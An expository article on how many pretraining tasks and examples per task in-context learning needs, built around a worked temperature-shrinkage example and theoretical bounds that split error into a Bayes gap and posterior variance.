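# How much pretraining data in-context learning needs: numbers of tasks, examples per task, and error on new tasks

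## Two levels of sampling: tasks, and examples within tasks

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to perform a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights. For example, a user can show a language model four product reviews labeled positive or negative, add an unlabeled fifth, and get a sensible label for it. Models acquire this ability during pretraining, the long first phase of training on a large body of data. How much data they need depends partly on its composition, because a trainer can add either more tasks or more examples of each task.

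Web text isn't divided into tasks, so theorists study the question on synthetic data. They train a sequence model, usually a transformer (the neural-network architecture behind most language models), on many short datasets, each following its own rule. Then they test the model on a dataset that follows a new rule.

### The sampling model

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, set out the procedure in a form that most of the theory shares:

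1. Draw a task from the meta-distribution. A task is a rule or distribution that generates input-output pairs, such as one particular regression function f. The meta-distribution is the probability distribution over tasks.
2. Draw N inputs and compute an output for each, y = f(x) + noise. These pairs are the examples.
3. Draw one more input, the query, whose output the model has to predict. The examples and the query together make one pretraining sequence.
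4. Repeat the first three steps T times, independently.
5. Fit a single model to all T sequences.
6. Draw a new task from the same meta-distribution, give the model n examples of it and a query, and compare the prediction with the truth.

Wakayama and Suzuki also let the first step choose among types of task, say linear functions and polynomials, before it picks a function of that type. Five quantities recur in the theory, under different letters in different papers:

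| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | number of pretraining sequences |
| K | number of distinct tasks among those sequences (task diversity) |
| N | number of examples in each pretraining sequence |
| n | number of examples in the test prompt |
| d | dimension of the inputs |

Most proofs assume that every sequence has a fresh task, so the number of distinct tasks, K, equals the number of sequences, T. If a trainer builds 10,000 sequences from only 100 tasks, then T = 10,000 and K = 100, and reusing tasks has a separate effect on the error on new tasks.

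The *ICL risk* of a model M is its expected squared error on the query of a new task,

R(M) = E[(M(D, x) − f(x))²],

where D is the set of examples in the prompt, x is the query, and the average runs over tasks, examples and queries. Wakayama and Suzuki measure the error against the noiseless output f(x) and average it over all prompt lengths up to N. Other authors measure it against the noisy output y. That adds the noise variance to every model's risk and leaves the differences between models alone.

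The trainer does not know the meta-distribution and so cannot compute R(M). Instead, the trainer can choose, from some class of models, the one with the lowest average loss on the T pretraining sequences, called the *empirical risk minimiser*. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the class of all transformers with a given number of layers and heads and a limit on the size of the weights. In practice, gradient descent only approximates the minimiser.

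The *Bayes predictor* makes the best possible prediction from the prompt, given knowledge of the meta-distribution. Under squared error, this prediction is a posterior mean. It is the average of f(x) over tasks, with the meta-distribution as the prior and each task reweighted by how well it fits the examples. For any fixed prompt, the mean of an uncertain quantity minimizes the expected squared distance from it, and a predictor that does best on every prompt also does best on average.

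*Excess risk* is risk above a benchmark, so a figure for it means little without the benchmark. Some papers use the noise level, which is the error that remains even when the new task is known. Others use the risk of the Bayes predictor, which is given the meta-distribution but not the new task, or the risk of the best model in the class.

### A worked example: room temperatures

Suppose each task is to predict the true temperature of one room in a very large building. Across the building, true temperatures follow a normal distribution with mean m = 20 degrees and variance τ² = 4, so a typical room is about two degrees from the mean. A poor thermometer adds independent normal noise with variance σ² = 16 to every reading. The tasks have no inputs, so the prompt is just a list of n readings from a new room.

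Four readings from a new room average 24 degrees. One could simply answer 24, and the expected squared error of that policy is σ²/n = 4. But someone who knows the building also knows that rooms at 24 degrees are uncommon, and that an average of four such readings is routinely two degrees out. The Bayes predictor combines the two facts:

prediction = m + w(ȳ − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where ȳ is the average of the prompt. Here w = 4/(4 + 4) = 1/2 and the prediction is 22 degrees. Statisticians call this shrinkage, since it pulls the prompt's average towards the population mean. Its expected squared error is σ²/(n + σ²/τ²) = 16/(n + 4), which for four readings is 2.

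| Readings in the prompt (n) | Weight on the prompt's average (w) | Error of the plain average | Error of the Bayes predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 16.00 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.875 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The last column is the *posterior variance*, the error the Bayes predictor still makes because the prompt does not fully identify the task. Shrinkage matters most when the prompt is short. Excess risk also depends heavily on the benchmark. At n = 4, the plain average has an excess risk of 4 over the noise level but only 2 over the Bayes predictor.

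Linear regression behaves the same way. Bai and colleagues note that if each task's coefficients come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the Bayes predictor is ridge regression. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, which here is the population mean. The penalty grows with the noise, and its influence shrinks as examples accumulate.

The model has to learn from pretraining that m is 20 and τ² is 4. Given N readings from each of T rooms (not counting the query's answer, which is one more), the natural estimate of m is the average of all the readings, which has variance (τ² + σ²/N)/T. With N = 4 and ten rooms, this variance is 0.8. A predictor given four new readings puts a weight of 1/2 on the estimate, so its error rises from 2 to 2 + (1/2)² × 0.8 = 2.2. With 100 rooms the error is 2.02, and with 1,000 it is 2.002.

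The learner also has to estimate τ², the variance between rooms. If the noise variance is known, four readings from each of 100 rooms give an estimate of τ² with a standard error of about 1.1. If that estimate is one standard error too low, the learner shrinks each room's average too far toward the overall mean, giving the room's average a weight of 0.42 instead of the correct 0.5. This adds about 0.06 to its error.

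More rooms bring the extra error from both sources towards zero, but only more readings from the new room can take the total error below 2. This division holds well beyond the normal case. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) makes the same distinction for families of regression functions. More training tasks can reduce the extra error from selecting a procedure, but the model still observes the new function only through the n examples in its prompt.

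A trained model need not compute m and τ² explicitly. It can instead use a predictor of the form b + aȳ, where a and b are adjustable. The empirical risk minimiser among these predictors is an ordinary regression line through T points, one per room, with the average of the room's N readings on the horizontal axis and the query's reading on the vertical axis. For N = 4, the slope tends to 0.5 and the intercept to 10 as T grows, so the line converges to the Bayes predictor. At finite T, its excess risk over the Bayes predictor is about 36/T, which is the number of fitted parameters (2) times the residual variance (18), divided by the number of rooms.

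That line's slope suits only prompts of four readings. On prompts of twelve, where the right weight is 0.75, its error is 1.33, which is no better than the plain average's and a third higher than the Bayes predictor's. N and n therefore have to be treated separately. This mismatch is also a reason to train on all prompt lengths at once, as Wakayama and Suzuki do by scoring the model's prediction after every example in the sequence.

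An experiment with transformers shows the same effect on a less trivial family. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, pretrained one model on all quadratic polynomials in five variables, a family with 21 free coefficients, and another on a hidden two-dimensional subspace of that family, with all other training settings the same. They tested both on identical prompts from the subspace. With four examples, the first model's mean squared error was 0.667 and the second's was 0.078. Ridge regression, fitted afresh to each prompt with no pretraining, had an error of 0.677 with four examples, and 20 was the smallest number of examples tested at which it beat 0.078. The second model's knowledge of the population of tasks therefore substituted for very roughly sixteen examples in the prompt. With 20 examples, the first model's error was still 0.267, compared with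 0.038 for ridge regression, so pretraining on a broader family does not guarantee even the performance of a textbook method.

### Why TN examples are not TN pieces of evidence

Pretraining on T sequences of N examples gives the model TN examples in total. TN is usually the wrong sample size for learning about the meta-distribution, because all the examples in a sequence share one task.

The building makes this easy to quantify. A reading from a random room has variance τ² + σ² = 20, so 10,000 readings from 10,000 different rooms give the building's mean with variance 20/10,000 = 0.002. Other arrangements of the same 10,000 readings do worse:

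| Rooms (T) | Readings per room (N) | Variance of the estimated mean | Equivalent number of independent readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0020 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0056 | about 3,570 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0416 | about 480 |

The loss comes from τ², the variation between rooms. In the variance formula (τ² + σ²/N)/T, extra readings per room shrink only σ²/N, which is thermometer noise. If a room is three degrees warmer than average, every reading taken in it is expected to be three degrees above average too. With 100 rooms, even infinitely many readings per room give an estimate only as precise as 500 independent readings would.

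Each room needs at least two readings, because single readings don't show how much of the variance of 20 is between rooms and how much comes from the thermometer. Without that split, the right amount of shrinkage is unknown. The query's answer can serve as the second reading.

Repeated readings in the same room do help to estimate the thermometer's noise variance, σ², which is the same in all rooms. Each room with N readings contributes N − 1 independent pieces of evidence about it, so 100 rooms with 100 readings each determine σ² to within about 1.4 per cent, while the estimate of τ² is still uncertain by about 15 per cent. How much an extra example per sequence helps therefore depends on what the tasks have in common. Every example helps to estimate anything that is exactly the same in all tasks, but if the tasks only come from the same distribution, learning that distribution takes many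 tasks.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024) make the corresponding point about text in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*. Every document in a corpus gives information about the parameters shared across the corpus, but only a document's own words give information about what is specific to that document.

### Learning to learn

Long before in-context learning, statisticians modeled cases like the building with hierarchical Bayesian models, in which the parameters of related problems come from a common distribution that is itself unknown. Machine learning researchers took up the same problem in the 1990s under the name "learning to learn".

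*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) gave the two-level sampling scheme its standard form. An *environment* is a probability distribution over learning tasks (a meta-distribution). The learner receives N examples from each of T tasks drawn from the environment. It then tries to choose a hypothesis space, a restricted set of candidate functions, that contains a good solution to most tasks the environment is likely to produce. Baxter's running example is handwriting, where a preprocessing step that removes small rotations and shifts from an image helps with every character, including ones the learner has never seen. Baxter also reports an earlier experiment in which a measure of distance between images, trained on 400 Japanese characters, was then used for 2,600 new ones.

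The main theorem requires both numbers to be large: enough tasks to reveal the nature of the environment, and enough examples of each to reveal the nature of the task. For a neural network that computes r features with W adjustable weights and adds a simple output layer for each task, the sufficient sizes for accuracy ε are, up to logarithmic factors,

T of order W/ε², and N of order (r + 1 + W/T)/ε².

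The number of tasks, T, has to match the complexity of the features they share. The number of examples needed per task falls as T rises, because examples from every task help to learn the features, and it levels off at the number needed to learn the r output weights alone. The first condition already makes W/T negligible. Sharing features is more useful when the goal is to do well only on the T training tasks, where the second condition is enough.

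Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, tightened this kind of analysis. Their predictors have two parts, a representation that all tasks share and a "head", a simple function fitted separately for each task on top of it. For a new task the learner keeps the representation and fits a new head to N fresh examples, so in their setting n = N. With a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

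excess risk ≤ A/√T + B/√N + √(8 ln(4/δ)/T),

where A reflects the complexity of the representations and B that of the heads, for typical classes of both. The benchmark is demanding: the best representation together with the best head for each task, chosen with full knowledge of that task.

The first and third terms do not depend on N. At 95 per cent confidence, the third term alone is 0.59 for 100 tasks and 0.06 for 10,000, however many examples each task has. If only error on the training tasks matters, a companion theorem replaces the first term with one of order 1/√(TN), which shrinks as the total number of examples grows. The difference arises because the original bound covers tasks the learner has not seen. Maurer and colleagues justify it with an extreme case in which each task always produces the same single input-output pair. Further examples of a task are then copies of the first,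 so the learner has T data points whatever the value of N.

This barrier applies only when nothing is assumed about the tasks beyond a common distribution. In *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) accept that the dependence on T cannot improve under that assumption alone, even with unlimited examples per task, so they add structure. When all tasks use exactly the same low-dimensional representation, and the training tasks together cover its directions, the error from learning the representation falls with the product TN. The representation corresponds to the noise variance in the thermometer example.

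*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in-context learning from supervised and multi-task learning by what the predictor takes as input. In ordinary supervised learning, the predictor is a function of x fitted to one task. In multi-task learning, it applies a different head for each task to a shared representation of x. An in-context learner is a single function that takes both the dataset and the query as input, and it serves every task unchanged, without task-specific heads.

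So pretraining also has to find the method of learning from examples, which Baxter and Maurer and colleagues fix in advance. This can reduce error. In the building example, a head that fits one constant per room by least squares returns the plain average, with an error of 4 for four readings, whereas a predictor trained across rooms can learn shrinkage and get close to 2. But pretraining then has to search a much larger class, since it contains learning procedures as well as features.

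Bai and colleagues show that the risk of the empirical risk minimiser among transformers exceeds that of the best transformer in its class by at most a term of order √(C/T), where C grows with the network's width and its number of layers and heads. Each sequence counts as one observation, so longer sequences do not reduce this term. For linear regression, the excess risk over the best linear predictor for each task is at most of order √(κ²d²/T) + dσ²/N, up to logarithmic factors, where κ measures how unevenly the inputs spread across directions. As in the older bounds, the first term falls with the number of tasks and the second with the number of examples. These are upper bounds, and the square root in the first term is probably pessimistic for problems this regular, since the excess risk of the regression line through the rooms fell as 1/T.

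## What pretraining can reduce and what only the prompt can reduce

With data from ten rooms, the predictor in the building example had an expected error of 2.2 on four new readings. More rooms could remove the 0.2 but not the 2. The squared error of every in-context learner splits this way, and Wakayama and Suzuki build their theory on the identity

ICL risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The *Bayes gap* is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the Bayes predictor's on the same prompt. It equals the model's excess risk over the Bayes predictor. The posterior variance does not depend on the model.

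### Why the two parts add up

Take prompts with n examples. Write M for the model's prediction, M* for the Bayes predictor's prediction, and f for the true output at the query. The model's error is a sum of two differences,

f − M = (f − M*) + (M* − M),

and squaring and averaging gives

E[(f − M)²] = E[(f − M*)²] + E[(M* − M)²] + 2E[(f − M*)(M* − M)].

The first term on the right is the posterior variance, and the second is the Bayes gap. The cross term averages to zero. For a fixed prompt, both predictions are fixed, so M* − M is a constant. Only f is uncertain, because many tasks could have produced the same prompt. M* is by definition the average of f over those tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities, so f − M* averages to zero, and so does its product with a constant. This holds for every prompt, so it also holds on average over prompts.

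A trained model also depends on its random pretraining data. But the test task is independent of those data, so one can hold them fixed as well and repeat the argument, which does not depend on the architecture.

The identity helps interpret experiments in which nobody computed the Bayes predictor. For example, Shi and colleagues' two transformers had errors of 0.667 and 0.078 on identical four-example prompts. Both errors include the same posterior variance, so the difference of 0.589 is entirely a difference in Bayes gap, caused by what the two models learned in pretraining.

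Pretraining can change M but not the population of test tasks, the noise or the number of examples in the prompt, so it affects only the gap. On average, adding examples to the prompt reduces the posterior variance or leaves it unchanged, but a single example can increase it. For instance, if the earlier examples seemed to come from a linear function and the next point falls far off the line, the range of plausible tasks widens.

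### How fast the Bayes gap closes

The identity doesn't show how much pretraining is needed to make the gap small. Wakayama and Suzuki answer this for a simplified transformer. Their *uniform-attention* transformer gives every example in the prompt equal weight, whereas ordinary attention uses weights that depend on the prompt's content. An encoder network turns each input-output pair into m non-negative numbers, or features, that sum to one. (From here on, m is the number of features, not the building's mean.) The model averages these feature vectors over the prompt, and a decoder network predicts the output from the average and the query.

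Equal weights are reasonable because the examples in a prompt are independent draws from one task, so their order carries no information and the Bayes predictor ignores it. Wakayama and Suzuki also prove that averaging any model's predictions over all orderings of the prompt never increases its risk.

For the empirical risk minimiser in this class, they prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

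expected Bayes gap ≤ m^(−2a/(d+1)) + m/(TN) + 1/T.

Here d + 1 is the dimension of an input-output pair, and a (between 0 and 1) measures how smooth the Bayes predictor is. The gap is an average over all prompt lengths from 1 to N.

**The approximation term, m^(−2a/(d+1)).** This is the error of the best model with m features. The proof treats the features as a histogram by dividing the space of input-output pairs into m small cells, so the averaged features record the share of examples in each cell. A cell in d + 1 dimensions has a width of about m^(−1/(d+1)). Moving every example to the centre of its cell therefore shifts the Bayes prediction by at most about that width to the power a, and squaring the shift gives the term. The real construction blurs the cell boundaries so that ordinary neural networks can reproduce it. Because the model averages the features over the examples, the exponent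 depends on the dimension of one pair rather than that of the whole prompt.

**The estimation terms, m/(TN) and 1/T,** are the error from choosing a model using finite data. The proof counts how many models in the class differ noticeably from one another. The logarithm of this count is m + N, up to logarithmic factors. The m comes from the encoder, and the N comes from the decoder, because the count lets the decoder's output be chosen freely at each of the N positions. The training loss scores a prediction after every example, so T sequences give TN squared errors, and dividing m + N by TN gives m/(TN) + 1/T. The errors within a sequence are not independent, since each prompt extends the one before, so the proof uses the theory of sequential prediction within sequences and standard learning theory across them.

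Wakayama and Suzuki interpret 1/T as the error from covering the meta-distribution with only T draws. Their proof gets the term from a rather generous count of decoders, but a term of this size does occur in the building. Even with unlimited readings from every pretraining room, uncertainty about the overall mean adds (1/2)² × 4/T = 1/T to the error on four new readings.

In the bound of Bai and colleagues, the term for network size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sequences alone. Here the term for the encoder's features is inversely proportional to the total number of examples. The encoder is the same for every task, so every example helps to fit it, much as every reading in the building helped to estimate the thermometer's noise.

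#### Choosing the number of features

More features make the first term smaller and the second larger. The two are equal when m = (TN)^((d+1)/(d+1+2a)), and the bound becomes

(TN)^(−2a/(d+1+2a)) + 1/T.

With 10,000 sequences of 100 examples and a = 1, the formula gives:

| Input dimension (d) | Balancing number of features (m) | First term of the new bound | 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
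| 5 | about 31,600 | 0.032 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | about 301,000 | 0.30 | 0.0001 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparison with one another. Halving the first term takes many more examples as the dimension d grows: four times as many when d = 1, 16 times as many when d = 5, and about 2,900 times as many when d = 20. The 1/T term is smaller than the first term in every row, which affects how to divide a fixed total of examples between T and N. A later section covers that question.

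Wakayama and Suzuki point out that the exponent matches the minimax rate for estimating a smooth probability density in d + 1 dimensions. This is a reason to think the bound isn't loose, but it isn't a lower bound on the Bayes gap itself. The gap can close much faster for tasks with a simple parametric form, such as the regression line through the rooms, where it was about 36/T.

#### The smoothness condition and other limits

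The theorem requires that small changes to the prompt cause small changes in the Bayes prediction. When the examples and the query change, the prediction may change by at most a constant times the average of the distances they moved, each raised to the power a (a Hölder condition). The building satisfies this with a = 1, since changing one of n readings by one degree changes the Bayes prediction by w/n degrees, which is less than 1/n.

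Wakayama and Suzuki argue that the condition usually holds for linear regression, for regression on a fixed set of basis functions, and for mixtures of such families. It needs smooth task functions, bounded data and a posterior that no single example can change much. Their sufficient conditions are harder to meet with short prompts, because one requires the examples to cover every direction of the feature space, which is impossible with fewer examples than features. They present these conditions as convenient rather than necessary.

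The bound applies to a gap averaged over prompt lengths. Longer sequences shrink this average partly by adding long prompts, on which most sensible methods agree with the Bayes predictor. For example, the plain average of the readings uses no pretraining, yet its Bayes gap is 4.9 when averaged over prompts of 1 to 5 readings and 2.0 when averaged over prompts of 1 to 15. Someone who will always supply four examples should therefore not expect the same benefit from a larger N.

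Prompt length is another difficulty, because the Bayes predictor depends on the number of examples, n, which an average of features does not directly show. If four readings average 24 degrees, the predictor gives 22, but if twelve readings have the same average, it gives 23. The approximation argument constructs a separate decoder for each prompt length, while the trained model uses one decoder for all lengths. The result is therefore easiest to trust for a model that receives n as an extra input.

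The theorem does not extend to standard attention, because the weights depend on the whole prompt and the counting argument fails. The theorem is also about the exact minimiser of the training loss, which gradient descent may not find.

A companion theorem covers test inputs that follow a different distribution from the pretraining inputs, while the tasks and noise stay the same. For a model with fixed weights, the Bayes gap changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two prompt distributions, which is the smallest average distance prompts must move to turn one distribution into the other. The posterior variance can also change, for instance if the new inputs are clustered and give less information about the function elsewhere. That change is the same for every model, so better pretraining would not prevent it.

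### When the prompt must also reveal the type of task

When the meta-distribution mixes several types of task, the prompt has to reveal both the type and the particular function, and one might expect a broad mixture to make the posterior variance much larger. Wakayama and Suzuki show that the extra cost disappears quickly. If there are S types and the true one makes up a share p of all tasks, then

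posterior variance ≤ minimax risk of the true type + 5b² [((1 − p)/p) e^(−gn/2) + (S − 1) e^(−cn)].

The *minimax risk* of a type is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve on functions of that type with n examples. The constant b bounds the size of the functions. The rate g is the smallest average amount by which one example shifts the log-odds from a wrong type towards the true one, and c also depends on how much that shift varies between examples.

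The exponentials arise because each example multiplies the odds of a wrong type by a factor whose logarithm is negative on average, so after n examples those odds are typically around e^(−gn) times their starting value. To allow for unlucky examples, the proof uses only half of that exponent, and the last term covers the small chance that the odds shrink by less than this. Any probability left on wrong types adds variance in two ways. Those types have their own uncertainty, which adds at most b² per unit of probability, and their predictions differ from the true type's, which adds at most 4b².

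Suppose g = 1 and the true type makes up half of all tasks. After ten examples, the first exponential term is e^(−5), or about 0.007. If the true type makes up only 1 per cent of tasks, the term starts 99 times higher, and it takes about nine more examples to bring it down to 0.007. The number of types also has only a logarithmic effect on the number of examples needed, provided the types stay equally easy to tell apart. To tell a linear function from one built from nonlinear basis functions, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the noise plus the remaining uncertainty about the function, divided by the mean square of the part of the true function that the wrong type cannot fit.

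The remaining error reflects the difficulty of the true type and usually falls only as a power of n. Wakayama and Suzuki infer that benchmarks with very few examples mostly test whether a model can recognize the type of task, while longer prompts test learning within the type. This is reasonable when the types are well separated. When two types are nearly alike, identification is slow, but confusing them adds little error, which the fixed factor 5b² does not account for.

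The remaining error is at most the minimax risk, and it can be lower because the Bayes predictor also uses information about which functions of the true type are common. With four temperature readings from a room, the minimax risk over all possible temperatures is 4, which is the error of the plain average, while the Bayes predictor's error is the posterior variance, 2.

### The transformer experiments

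To test the theory on a more standard model, Wakayama and Suzuki trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and ordinary attention. Each task was a function of five inputs. Half of the tasks were linear, and the other half applied tanh to each input before taking a weighted sum. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The Bayes predictor has an exact formula for these tasks, so Wakayama and Suzuki could measure the Bayes gap directly.

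After pretraining on 12.8 million sequences, the model's error closely followed that of the Bayes predictor, with a Bayes gap below 0.01. After three or four examples, it had nearly reached the error of an oracle that is told the type of task. However, the types were easy to distinguish. The weights of the linear functions centred on +3 and those of the tanh functions on −3, so the sign of the relationship is enough to identify the type of most tasks.

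A harder version added a third type, in which each input is multiplied by its own absolute value. The differences between the three reported errors give a rough breakdown of the transformer's error at the lowest noise level:

| Examples in the prompt (n) | Transformer's error | Bayes gap | Uncertainty about the type | Error of the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 1.12 | 13.96 | 4.06 |
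| 3 | 1.81 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.047 | 0.096 | 0.013 |

With one example, nearly three quarters of the error comes from not knowing the type, and that part falls more than a hundredfold by the fifth example. Noise slows the identification of the type, as the theorem predicts. After five examples, the average posterior probability on wrong types is 0.001 at a noise level of 0.1 and 0.005 at 0.5. The oracle's error falls faster here than the uncertainty about the type, because five nearly noiseless examples almost determine five weights.

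#### Fitting the Bayes gap

Another set of runs varied the amount of pretraining. Wakayama and Suzuki trained models on 128 to 8,192 sequences of 5, 10 or 15 examples, and on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 sequences of 1 to 14 examples. The Bayes gap generally fell as either T or N rose. They then pooled the measurements and fitted three formulas, with free constants c₀, c₁ and c₂ and free exponents:

| Formula | Share of variation explained (R²) |
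|---|---|
| c₀ + c₁(TN)^(−β) + c₂/T | 0.912 |
| c₀ + c₁T^(−β) | 0.030 |
| c₀ + c₁N^(−γ) | 0.016 |

The comparison shows that the gap in these runs depended on both T and N, and that a formula of the theorem's shape can describe it. It is weak evidence for anything more specific, because the joint formula has an extra free constant and all three scores come from the data used for fitting. Any formula that combined T and N sensibly might have fit as well. Wakayama and Suzuki claim support only for the general form of the bound, not for its constants or exponents.

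The design also confounds two effects of N, because each model was tested on prompts with as many examples as its pretraining sequences. A larger N therefore meant both more pretraining data and a longer test prompt. A longer prompt can shrink the Bayes gap without any pretraining, as the plain average of room readings shows. Fixing the number of test examples, n, while varying N would separate the two effects.

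The very low scores of the single-variable formulas are puzzling. If the gap had been exactly proportional to 1/(TN), with the sequence counts doubling from 128 to 8,192, a straight line in 1/T would have explained about 30 per cent of the variation. A score of 3 per cent suggests that something else affected the gap, or that the fitting procedure settled on poor values. The amount of training may also have mattered. Every run used 10,000 steps of 64 sequences, so a model with 128 sequences trained on each one 5,000 times, and a model with 8,192 trained on each about 78 times.

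### A floor under any amount of pretraining

The bounds so far are only upper bounds on the posterior variance, so it could still be negligible in practice. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* gives a lower bound for smooth regression functions. For every sufficiently large n, there is a distribution of tasks on which no learning method can bring the expected error below a constant times a certain power of 1/n, however many independent pretraining tasks it has, and even if it is told the task distribution exactly. That power of 1/n is the minimax rate for smooth functions, which is derived in a later section.

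The proof constructs each task by dividing the input space into many small regions and flipping a fair coin for each one to decide whether the function has a bump there. The bumps are so narrow and low that the few noisy examples in a region cannot reliably show whether it has one. Any method therefore misjudges a fixed fraction of the regions, and each mistake adds to the squared error.

Pretraining can't help with this, because each task has its own coin flips. From a million earlier tasks, a model would learn the size and position of possible bumps and that half of them are present, but nothing about which ones are present in the new function. The new task is independent of the pretraining data, so conditioning on those data doesn't make the problem any easier. In the risk identity, the floor is a lower bound on the posterior variance of this distribution.

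The result depends on a varied distribution of tasks. If every task is the same function, say zero everywhere, a model that always answers zero makes no error even with an empty prompt. Likewise, in the building example, the posterior variance 16/(n + 16/τ²) shrinks to zero as the variance between rooms, τ², does. The lower bound is a worst case over task distributions, and the proof uses a different distribution for each n, with finer bumps for longer prompts. For any particular population of tasks, the error still can't fall below the posterior variance, but that variance may be far lower than the worst-case bound.

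The same work gives an upper bound for a transformer with standard attention, pretrained on sequences as long as the test prompt. A number of sequences that grows as a power of n is enough to bring its error within a constant factor of the worst-case rate. The error from choosing a model falls as 1/T, rather than with the product TN. This differs from Wakayama and Suzuki's bound partly because the training loss here covers only the final query, so each sequence supplies a single squared error.

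An accompanying experiment kept the prompt at 40,000 examples and increased T, the number of pretraining sequences. The mean squared error, in thousandths, was 14.5 with 100,000 sequences, 0.92 with 200,000, 0.54 with 500,000 and 0.51 with a million. The error levels off, as it would if there were a floor, but these results don't establish where the floor is. If the error above the floor fell as 1/T, the last two results would put the floor near 0.47, but the same curve would predict an error of about 0.64 at 200,000 sequences, where the actual error was 0.92. Larger runs also had more training steps, and there was only one run of each size.

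Local polynomial regression, a conventional method, had an error of 0.69 when given the true local geometry and smoothness of the problem. After pretraining on a million sequences, the transformer had a 27 per cent lower error on the same prompts. The regression method is designed for any function of a given smoothness, while the transformer could also learn from pretraining which functions were likely.

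### The same split under logarithmic loss

Language models predict probabilities for the next token, and their usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual next token. Jeon and colleagues analyze this loss for an ideal Bayesian learner that reads T documents of N tokens in order and predicts every token from everything before it. The learner knows neither the parameters shared across the corpus nor those specific to each document. Its loss has three parts: irreducible error, meta-learning error and intra-task error.

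The split follows from two facts about information. The learner's total expected loss equals the entropy of the whole corpus, a measure of its unpredictability. That entropy is the unpredictability that would remain if all the parameters were known, plus the information that the corpus carries about the parameters. Separating the shared parameters from the specific ones and dividing by TN gives

average loss = irreducible error + I(corpus; shared parameters)/(TN) + I(document; its own parameters | shared parameters)/N,

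where I(A; B) is the mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about B from observing A. The second term is the meta-learning error and the third is the intra-task error. More documents can reduce the meta-learning error, while the intra-task error depends on the length of each document.

The meta-learning error corresponds loosely to the Bayes gap, and the intra-task error to the posterior variance. Jeon and colleagues study an ideal learner, so their split includes no error from a limited architecture or imperfect training. But their analysis doesn't require examples to be independent given the task, so it suits text much better than the regression model does.

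The papers also define "irreducible" differently. Jeon and colleagues use it for the randomness that remains when the task is fully known, whereas Wakayama and Suzuki use it for the posterior variance, which more examples reduce. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) measures error against a "clairvoyant" predictor that knows both the shared and the task-specific parameters, so uncertainty about the new task counts as excess error.

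The product TN in the meta-learning term again reflects an average over positions. Suppose a learner knows both variances in the building but must learn the mean. After t rooms, the next room's readings carry about 1/(2t) units of information about the mean. In a long sequence, the first four readings supply about half of this information and the first twelve about three quarters. Since the total hardly depends on the number of readings, a longer sequence lowers the average error from not knowing the mean mainly by spreading that error over more readings. On the first few predictions in a new room, this error still falls mainly with the number of earlier rooms.

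## Linear regression learned by stochastic gradient descent

The bounds so far apply to the exact minimiser of the pretraining loss. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the error of a very small model after stochastic gradient descent on T tasks. The model is a single layer of linear attention (attention without the softmax).

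Each task is a vector β of d regression coefficients, which are independent and normal with mean zero and variance τ². The inputs are normal with mean zero and the same covariance matrix H in every task, and each output is y = βᵀx + noise, where the noise has variance σ². The trainer knows none of these quantities.

### One gradient step with a learned matrix

The model reduces the n examples in a prompt to one vector, the average of each input times its output,

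z = (x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ)/n,

and predicts xᵀΓz for the query x. Pretraining adjusts only the d-by-d matrix Γ.

This is one step of gradient descent on the prompt. For a linear regression that starts with all coefficients at zero, z is the direction in which the squared error falls fastest, so a step of size g gives the coefficients gz. The model uses a matrix in place of the number g, so it can take longer steps in some directions than in others. The model is also a form of attention, in which the layer scores each example by comparing its input with the query, then adds up the outputs weighted by their scores. Wu and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent if some blocks of the attention weights stay at zero.

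To find the best Γ, take coordinates along the principal directions of the inputs, so that the coordinates of x are uncorrelated and have variances λ₁, …, λ_d. In a very long prompt, z_j settles at λ_jβ_j. Dividing by λ_j then recovers the coefficient exactly, so the best matrix is the inverse of H. With N examples, z_j also contains sampling error, and its variance is

ν_j = τ²λ_j² + (Vλ_j + τ²λ_j²)/N,

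where V = τ²(λ₁ + … + λ_d) + σ² is the variance of a single output. The best linear estimate of β_j multiplies z_j by their covariance, τ²λ_j, divided by ν_j. The optimal matrix is therefore diagonal, with entries

γ_j = 1 / [V/(τ²N) + (1 + 1/N)λ_j].

The product w_j = λ_jγ_j is the share of the variance of z_j that comes from the task rather than from sampling, and it acts as a shrinkage weight, like w in the building example. Suppose the inputs vary equally in 20 directions, with λ_j = 1/20 and τ² = σ² = 1. The best multiplier γ_j is 20 for an infinitely long prompt but only 6.6 for a prompt of 20 examples. With 20 examples, w_j is therefore about 0.33, and the model's error above the noise level is 0.67, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero.

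### How the error falls with the number of tasks

The prediction is the sum of Γ_ij x_i z_j over all pairs of coordinates. Pretraining is therefore an ordinary linear regression on the d² features x_i z_j, and each sequence is one data point.

Stochastic gradient descent starts from Γ = 0 and makes one pass through T sequences, each with a new task. After each sequence, it changes Γ by the step size times the prediction error times xzᵀ. The step size starts at η and halves after every T/log T sequences, which gives about log T stages. Wu and colleagues call the length of one stage, T_eff = T/log T, the effective number of tasks.

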